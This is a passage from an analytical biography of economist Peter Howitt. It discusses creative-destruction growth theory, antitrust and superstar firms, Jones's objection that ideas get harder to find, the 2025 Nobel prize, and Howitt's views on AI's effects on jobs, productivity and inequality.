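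This goes further than the 2005 study. A curve that peaks near the middle of the sample implies that more competition would have reduced innovation in a large share of British industries. But Howitt has another argument that doesn't depend on the curve. In his *Acceptance speech* (2021) for the BBVA award, he said that successful innovators often use their size and money to block the next generation by lobbying, influencing regulators and campaigning for protection. An incumbent that does this escapes competition without innovating.

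In Kevin Carmichael's *What's worrying Canada's Nobel Prize-winning economist* (2025), Howitt attributes much of the slowdown in American productivity to "superstar" firms. In many industries, the market share of the top one, two or three firms has grown dramatically since about 2000. Those firms can surround their products with patents that a newcomer cannot avoid infringing, or buy possible rivals early. Howitt thinks competition authorities pay too much attention to prices and too little to innovation. He expects the same is true in Canada, though he said he had been away too long to have precise ideas about its recent problems.

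Aghion and Howitt's 2023 article describes two versions of this explanation. In one, by Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates, leaders have become better at keeping their knowledge to themselves, partly through defensive patents, so laggards give up. In the other, by Aghion and four co-authors, information technology allowed the best firms to expand into more markets. Productivity grew quickly from 1995 to 2005 as they expanded, but growth then slowed because other firms no longer saw much point in competing with them.

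The second version makes the policy problem harder than Howitt's interviews suggest. The superstars grew because they were more productive, and their expansion produced both the boom and the slowdown, so a government that had stopped them in 1995 would also have prevented the boom. The article makes a more defensible proposal, that authorities reviewing a merger should consider its effect on future innovation and entry. Even that involves a trade-off, because many founders start companies hoping to sell them to a large firm.

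Since the prize, both sides of the American antitrust debate have used the theory to support their position. ICLE's *What Competition Scholars Should Know About the 2025 Economics Nobel*, from a research centre sceptical of intervention, uses it to argue against judging competition by the number of firms. The Sling (2025), a publication that favours enforcement, replies that the laureates say competition can encourage research. ICLE is right that the number of firms is a poor measure, since two evenly matched firms can compete harder than ten unequal ones. But that does not justify leaving dominant firms alone, and Howitt clearly sides with The Sling on enforcement. Smith makes the more practical objection that governments cannot directly set the level of competition, so knowing the shape of the curve would not tell them which cases to bring.

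### Jones's objection

Jones pointed out that the number of American scientists and engineers in research had risen about fivefold between 1950 and the late 1980s. The 1992 model implied that growth should have risen about fivefold too, but productivity growth had shown no upward trend.

His solution was to assume that ideas get harder to find. If each 1% rise in productivity makes the next one 3% harder, steady growth of 1% a year needs 3% more researchers every year. In the long run, that is possible only if the population keeps growing. Economists call this semi-endogenous growth, because research still drives progress but policy can no longer change its long-run rate.

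Howitt's reply, "Steady Endogenous Growth with Population and R&D Inputs Growing" (1999), used an idea from the economist Alwyn Young. A larger economy has more products, and researchers divide their efforts among them. If 1,000 researchers work on 100 products, each product has ten people improving it. If the economy doubles, there are 2,000 researchers and 200 products, and still ten people on each. Growth becomes

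*g* = λ(*n*/*N*) · ln γ,

where *N* is the number of products. If *N* grows in line with population, growth depends on the share of people who do research. A fivefold increase in researchers then has no effect on growth if the number of products has also risen fivefold. Unlike Jones's version, Howitt's still allows a research subsidy to raise growth permanently.

Jones answered that this requires a coincidence, because the number of products has to grow exactly as fast as the population. If each doubling of the population brings only 87% more products, researchers per product rise by about 7% each time, and growth slowly accelerates again. In Howitt's model, the number of products grows with the population because more people create and support more new products, but the result still depends on the proportion being exact.

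Joonkyung Ha and Howitt tested the argument against data in 2007. If Jones was right, they reasoned, slower growth in the number of researchers should eventually mean slower productivity growth. Since the 1950s, growth in the number of researchers had slowed sharply, but productivity growth had shown no clear downward trend. The share of American output spent on research had been fairly steady, as Howitt's version requires. Statistical tests of the long-run relationships also favoured his version. However, Jones's theory allows growth to stay high for decades while the economy adjusts, so half a century of data is short for telling the two theories apart.

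The most damaging evidence came from Nicholas Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Michael Webb in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (2020). (Bloom had also worked with Howitt on the 2005 study.) The four economists found that American research effort had increased 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth had fallen. That alone would not refute Howitt's model, since the effort might have spread over more products, so they also looked at single products. Computer chips kept doubling in density about every two years, but each doubling came to require 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity also fell in crop yields and medicine.

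Under Howitt's mechanism, researchers working on one product should remain as productive as ever, but the chip researchers clearly didn't. Even if a modern chip counts as many products, each with its own specialists, that seems unlikely to account for a factor of 18. By 2023 Aghion and Howitt accepted that there was "good evidence" that ideas may be harder to get. They still found explanations based on dominant firms more successful, because those also account for rising profits.

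The dispute remains open in 2025–26, though the product-level evidence favours Jones. Conversable Economist's *A Nobel for the Economics of Technology* (2025) calls the prize fully deserved but considers innovation-driven growth "not yet fully explained", and objects to the Nobel committee's claim that the winners had explained it. The two effects could also operate together, with research spreading over more products while each product becomes harder to improve.

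For policy, the difference is smaller than it sounds. Suppose productivity grows by 1% a year and a subsidy permanently increases the number of researchers by 10%. In either theory, growth at first rises to about 1.1%. In Howitt's it stays there, and after fifty years productivity is about 5% higher than without the subsidy. In Jones's, if ideas get harder to find at the rate in the earlier example, half of the extra growth disappears in about 23 years, and after fifty years productivity is about 2.5% higher. Jones's theory implies slower growth in the far future, especially if populations stop growing. It also weakens Howitt's account of the American slowdown, since stricter antitrust policy can't do much about the part that comes from harder research.

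### Honours before 2025

Howitt became a fellow of the Royal Society of Canada in 1992 and of the Econometric Society in 1994, and was president of the Canadian Economics Association in 1993–94. The University of Guelph, in his home town, gave him an honorary doctorate in 2009, and Wilfrid Laurier University gave him another in 2016. His largest award before the Nobel was the BBVA Foundation's Frontiers of Knowledge Award in economics, finance and management, which he shared with Aghion. The Foundation's profile of him gives the year of the award as 2019, but his CV gives 2020. The committee met remotely because of the pandemic, and he gave his acceptance speech in September 2021.

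## The 2025 Nobel prize and his views on artificial intelligence

On 13 October 2025 the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2025) awarded the economics prize "for having explained innovation-driven economic growth". Mokyr received one half "for having identified the prerequisites for sustained growth through technological progress". Aghion and Howitt shared the other half "for the theory of sustained growth through creative destruction".

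Howitt was asleep when the prize was announced. He told Cassoff (2025), in *‘Head over heels in love with economics’*, that he had gone to bed without charging his phone, quite confident that he would not get the call. A Swedish journalist reached him on his wife's phone at a quarter past six, and he thought at first that it was a practical joke. Khaleej Times' *Job-destroying potential* (2025) reports that Howitt remembered replying "Sure, sure, sure" when Aghion predicted in 1987 that their work would win a Nobel prize.

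### Mokyr's half of the prize

The 1992 model explains what keeps growth going in an economy where firms already do research. Mokyr, who teaches at Northwestern University, asked why sustained growth began only about two centuries ago. According to Nobel Prize Outreach, incomes in Britain and Sweden rose and fell with almost no upward trend from the early fourteenth century to the early eighteenth, despite inventions such as the printing press. Over the past 200 years they have grown by about 1.5% a year, enough to multiply them nearly twentyfold.

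Mokyr's explanation depends on two kinds of knowledge. Prescriptive knowledge is knowing how to do something, as in a recipe or a set of drawings. Propositional knowledge is knowing why it works. Before the Industrial Revolution, craftsmen had plenty of prescriptive knowledge but little propositional knowledge, so they could use a technique without seeing how to improve it, and they wasted effort on hopeless projects such as turning other metals into gold. The Scientific Revolution brought the two together. Steelmakers, for example, made better steel once they understood how oxygen removes carbon from molten iron.

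Britain also had many skilled artisans and engineers who could turn designs into products people would buy. Its institutions, including Parliament, allowed groups threatened by a new technology to bargain over it but made it harder for them to block it.

Mokyr's account explains something that Aghion and Howitt had assumed. In their model, every innovation raises productivity by the same proportion, and people can always find the next one if enough of them look for it. This was apparently not true for most of history. But a government cannot use Mokyr's account to judge whether firms are doing too much research or too little, which Aghion and Howitt built their model to analyse.

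The two halves of the prize are also linked by the subject of resistance to innovation. In the 1992 model, incumbents lose their profits without a fight when a better product arrives. Mokyr's history describes many people who fought back, and Howitt now makes the same conflict central to what he says about artificial intelligence (AI).

### The lecture in Stockholm

Howitt delivered his prize lecture, *Creative Destruction and Economic Growth* (2025), at Stockholm University on 8 December. According to Brown University (2025), he described how he and Aghion developed the model and then discussed what it implies today, including for international trade and generative AI.

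He told the audience that he worried "a little bit about AI". Brown quotes him as adding that generative AI could displace a significant number of jobs, because it automates complex cognitive work as well as routine tasks. That sentence probably came from ChatGPT, as it closely fits what he described in Marketplace's *Nobel laureate Peter Howitt on the transformative power of AI*, an interview from the same week. He said that while preparing the lecture he had asked ChatGPT for a serious paragraph on the potential of generative AI to destroy jobs. It took five seconds, and he found the result accurate and "quite subtle". He put one such paragraph in the lecture for effect, intending to tell people that he hadn't written it.

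### Why output can stall at first

Howitt's view of AI comes mostly from research on general-purpose technologies, such as steam power, electricity and computing, which are used across most of the economy. He and Aghion studied these technologies in the 1990s and wrote a chapter about them in their 1998 book.

Aghion and Howitt started from a model by Elhanan Helpman and Manuel Trajtenberg, in which a new general-purpose technology is useless until people invent the components that go with it. Those people have to stop producing other things, so output falls before it rises. Aghion and Howitt liked the mechanism but thought the timing was wrong. In the model the slump comes as soon as the technology does, whereas electricity and computers took decades to have much visible effect. They therefore added imitation to the model. A firm seldom works out by itself how to use a radically new technology.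 It waits until a similar firm has succeeded and then copies it. As a result, few firms experiment in the early years, and later a great many do so at once.

Suppose an economy has 100 equal industries. Each industry that adopts the technology has a tenth of its staff spend five years working out how to use it, and afterwards produces 20% more than before. Two industries start in the first five years, eight in the next five, then 40, another 40 and the last ten.

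| Five-year period | Industries adapting | Industries finished | Total output (100 at the start) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 99.8 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 99.6 |
| 3 | 40 | 10 | 98 |
| 4 | 40 | 50 | 106 |
| 5 | 10 | 90 | 117 |
| 6 | 0 | 100 | 120 |

Output barely changes for ten years, then dips, and the gains arrive after year 15. If 20 industries started in every period instead, output would dip immediately and pass its old level in the second period. In a real economy that is growing for other reasons, a dip of this size would look like a few years of slow growth.

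Howitt uses more everyday examples in interviews. He reminded Carmichael of Solow's remark that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. People in the 1980s spent a lot of time learning to use word processors. Firms kept employing secretaries for staff who now typed their own letters, and offices that had gone digital kept making photocopies, so they were paying for two technologies to do the work of one. In an April 2026 lecture in Atlanta, described in Emory University's *Nobel laureate economist’s talk focuses on ‘creative destruction’* (2026), he recalled that lunch conversation at the faculty club shifted from the latest research paper to how to space paragraphs after personal computers arrived.

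His other example is electricity, which did little for manufacturing productivity for a long time. Bigger gains required further innovations that used the new power source, and Howitt mentioned Henry Ford's assembly line to Cassoff as an example. Ford's workers were not especially skilled, but they earned unprecedented wages.

### The boom and the bankruptcies

Based on these cases, Howitt expects the real benefits of AI to take perhaps decades. Before then he expects an enormous investment boom, like those in railways in the nineteenth century and internet companies in the 1990s, followed by "a huge number of bankruptcies and collapses". On the day of the award he was already describing the industry as in a "big shakeout", according to Asia Business Daily's *Nobel Laureate Howitt's Advice*. He told Carmichael that he found this boom unusual because many investors admit it is a bubble but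 are confident of getting out in time, and that they can't all be right. He thought Canada was about as well placed as any country to absorb a crash because its banks are conservative and sensibly regulated.

Howitt also expects the companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to collect much of the profit from AI. But he regards their models mainly as intermediate products, like the steel in a car, and national output counts only final products. A bank's spending on AI therefore adds to output only if the bank uses it to provide better or cheaper services. A subscription that someone buys for personal use does count directly. On this view, the size of the AI industry is a poor measure of AI's contribution to the economy.

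### Jobs that nobody can foresee

In the podcast from Nobel Prize Outreach, Howitt asked listeners to imagine North America 150 years ago, when half the population had to work on farms. Suppose someone had told those people, correctly, that little more than 1% would one day be enough to feed everybody. They would have wondered what the other 49% would do. Answers like flying a jet or writing a blog would have made no sense to them, because those jobs depended on inventions nobody had made yet.

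Howitt said that no theorem in economics makes new jobs inevitable, but that they have always appeared before and he sees every reason to think they will again. He sounded less sure a few days before the lecture, when he told Brown University that "we can only hope" AI would follow the pattern and called the present stage "a scary ride". By the time of the Emory lecture, his advice was not to panic. According to the description of an undated World Economic Forum video, *AI*, he believes that "we'll all be winners".

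These statements are easier to reconcile if the winners are mostly future generations. Howitt told Segarra that the first Industrial Revolution hurt the hand textile workers whose skills lost their value, but that everyone since has gained from it.

At Emory University, Howitt named customer service, computer coding and business software as fields where AI puts jobs at risk. He expected less disruption where empathy is essential, as in health care, education, government and human resources. He gives radiology as an example of a job that will change without disappearing. Computers can already do much of the scan reading, but patients still need someone to talk to them about a diagnosis and what to do next. He expects AI to make that part of the job more productive, though radiologists have not traditionally trained for it. He thinks schools should put more emphasis on teamwork, leadership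 and empathy, which research had shown to be valuable before the current wave of AI.

### Regulation, retraining and who gets the money

At the news conference on the day of the award, Howitt said that the conflict between AI's possibilities and its potential to destroy jobs was "going to have to be regulated", because private incentives would not resolve it in the way best for society. Mokyr told reporters that machines move people to more interesting work, and that he worried more about a shortage of workers as populations age than about job losses.

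Howitt has since given two reasons for regulating AI. The first is that developers can build a technology in ways that mostly replace workers or in ways that mostly make them more productive, and a firm has no reason to consider what happens to the people it lets go. The second is that in a democracy, a technology that most people do not support will run into trouble, he told Marketplace, because those who stand to lose will find ways to block it, which is the resistance Mokyr describes.

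His main proposal for steering technology, which he described to Segarra, is to make it difficult but not impossible to dismiss long-serving workers. Suppose a firm can buy either a system that replaces a clerk and saves $50,000 a year or one that lets her do work worth an extra $40,000 a year. If the firm can dismiss her freely, it buys the first. If dismissing her costs the equivalent of $15,000 a year, the first system saves only $35,000 and the firm buys the second. Inventors then have more reason to develop systems of the second kind.

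In the same interview he praised Scandinavian flexicurity, in which the state supports and retrains people who lose their jobs. The two policies do not fit together well. Flexicurity usually goes with fairly easy dismissal, and Nobel Prize Outreach summarises it as protecting workers but not jobs. Strong job protection can make firms reluctant to hire, and it slows the movement of workers to more productive firms, a movement that Howitt's own theory treats as the source of growth. Retraining and income support are the more consistent part of his programme. He told Stacey that society is obliged to provide both through cooperation between government, business and universities.

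At a discussion hosted by the Stockholm School of Economics in December 2025, Howitt argued that Adam Smith's invisible hand, by which markets turn self-interest to everyone's benefit, does not work automatically for technological progress. The 1992 model supports this argument, but it leaves out unemployment, so it is not evidence for any particular way of protecting jobs.

Howitt has expressed different views on how AI will affect inequality. The ChatGPT experiment worried him. He told Marketplace that a very good speechwriter who used it for first drafts might write ten times as fast, and that this was "a recipe for growing inequality", although new services might spread the gains. Five months later, in Seoul, he argued that AI may reduce inequality, as Choi (2026) reports in *Nobel economist Howitt urges Korea to ‘wait and see’*. AI could widen the gap between the best speechwriters and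 the rest if it helps the best most, or narrow it if it brings beginners close to the level of experts.

Howitt spoke in Seoul on 15 May 2026 at a conference organised by the Korea Development Institute (KDI), a government think tank. According to KDI (2026), he said that AI requires a fundamental redesign of education, safety nets and finance. He then held a public discussion with Joonkyung Ha, his co-author on the 2007 test of growth theories, who was by then the South Korean president's senior secretary for economic growth.

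That same week, the president's policy chief had suggested returning part of the AI profits of chipmakers such as Samsung Electronics and SK hynix to the public, and the stock market had swung sharply. Howitt advised waiting, telling reporters that the firms already pay taxes that finance public services and that AI is too new for anyone to know what further sharing would do. He wanted the government to concentrate on start-ups and small firms instead, and to play a strong role in coordinating research, as the American defence research agency DARPA does. On the dispute over bonuses at Samsung, he thought that workers who share in the profits of good years should accept lower pay in bad ones.

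Howitt has pointed out a risk of waiting. In the podcast he said that society will soon be rich enough to take care of everybody "whether they can find a job or not", but that he was not confident it could organise this. He mentioned the influence of "fantastically wealthy billionaires" on American politics and called curbing their power a daunting problem. If AI profits make billionaires even richer, sharing those profits may be harder after ten years of waiting than it is now. Mokyr has a similar concern. Chicago Booth Review's *Capitalisn't*, from November 2026, describes him as less worried about AI than about the social and political institutions around it.

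The dangers Howitt discusses in these interviews and talks are economic and political, such as lost jobs, a financial crash and the power of the very rich. He uses "regulation" to mean influencing which technologies firms develop and what happens to the people displaced. In these sources he does not discuss the risk that people could lose control of AI systems, which is a separate argument for regulating them.

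### Whether AI is like steam and electricity

Howitt's optimism depends on AI resembling earlier general-purpose technologies, and there is a serious argument that it does not. In "We Won't Be Missed" (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo considers a future in which computers can do all economically valuable work. People may still do some of this work because the computing power is worth more elsewhere. But their wages settle at the cost of the computing power needed to do the same job, and labour's share of national income falls towards zero.

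Moving to new occupations would not protect workers from this. If the computing needed for an hour of someone's work costs $5, no employer will pay a person much more than $5 for it, whether the job is old or new. The grandchildren of farm workers could become mechanics and pilots because a tractor cannot repair a car or fly a plane. The history Howitt cites is therefore good evidence about machines that do a limited range of tasks, but much weaker evidence about a machine that could learn the new jobs as fast as people do.

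Part of his answer is that people will still want other people to do work that involves empathy. He may well be right, and health care, education and government together account for roughly a third of American jobs, but a lot of the work in those fields is paperwork. This argument also relies on customers preferring a human, whereas the one about farms relies on new work that machines can't do. His remark about looking after everybody whether or not they find a job suggests he takes the darker possibility seriously too.

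He has conceded more about the speed of change. "We don't have 150 years to find these new occupations," he said in the podcast. If farm work falls from 50% to 1% of the population over 150 years, it falls by about a third of a percentage point a year, slowly enough that much of the decline could happen through children choosing not to farm. If AI displaced 10% of workers in a decade, the change would be about three times as fast, and most of those affected would be mid-career.

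Early studies of employment partly supported each side. Yale University's Budget Lab found in October 2025 that the mix of American occupations had not changed unusually fast in the 33 months since ChatGPT appeared. But in "Canaries in the Coal Mine?" (August 2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen studied payroll records for workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service. Their employment had fallen by 13% relative to that of less exposed workers. The losses came mainly where AI was replacing people's work rather than assisting them, the distinction Howitt wants policy to act on. Neither study can test his claim about new jobs, because he expects them to appear much later.

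His productivity forecast is also hard to disprove. Ten years of flat output per hour would match the theory's predictions, and so would a rise after that. A large, early rise clearly caused by AI would count against the forecast, at least on timing.

Howitt told Segarra that the share of wages in national income has remained constant in the long run, but this already looks wrong. It was a reasonable summary for most of the twentieth century, but in the United States the share has fallen by several percentage points since 2000. The decline fits his own account of the American slowdown, since the dominant firms he blames for it take a growing share of income as profit.

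Howitt says he is no expert on how AI models work. In late 2025 he told Segarra that large language models "don't really generate ideas spontaneously" but imitate patterns in their data. He added that humans might do something similar at some level, and that "we just don't know yet". Later results count strongly against his doubt that the models generate ideas. In 2026, AI systems solved a series of mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. One was the Unique Games Conjecture, about how hard it is for computers to find even approximate answers to certain problems. In "The Mathocalypse" (October 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, considers the construction in OpenAI's AI-generated proof completely new. People had posed the problem, so Howitt may still be right that the models don't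 generate ideas "spontaneously", but it is hard to call a new construction imitation.

In April 2026 he told students at Western University that AI was a "tremendous research assistant" whose output they must verify. In his 1992 model, each extra researcher means one fewer worker in production. If AI is becoming more than an assistant and can do some of the research itself, innovations could come faster without taking workers from production, and each new incumbent would lose its position sooner. The slow stage in the history of electricity and computers also consisted largely of research, as firms worked out how to use the new technology. If AI can help with that work, its benefits may not take decades to arrive.
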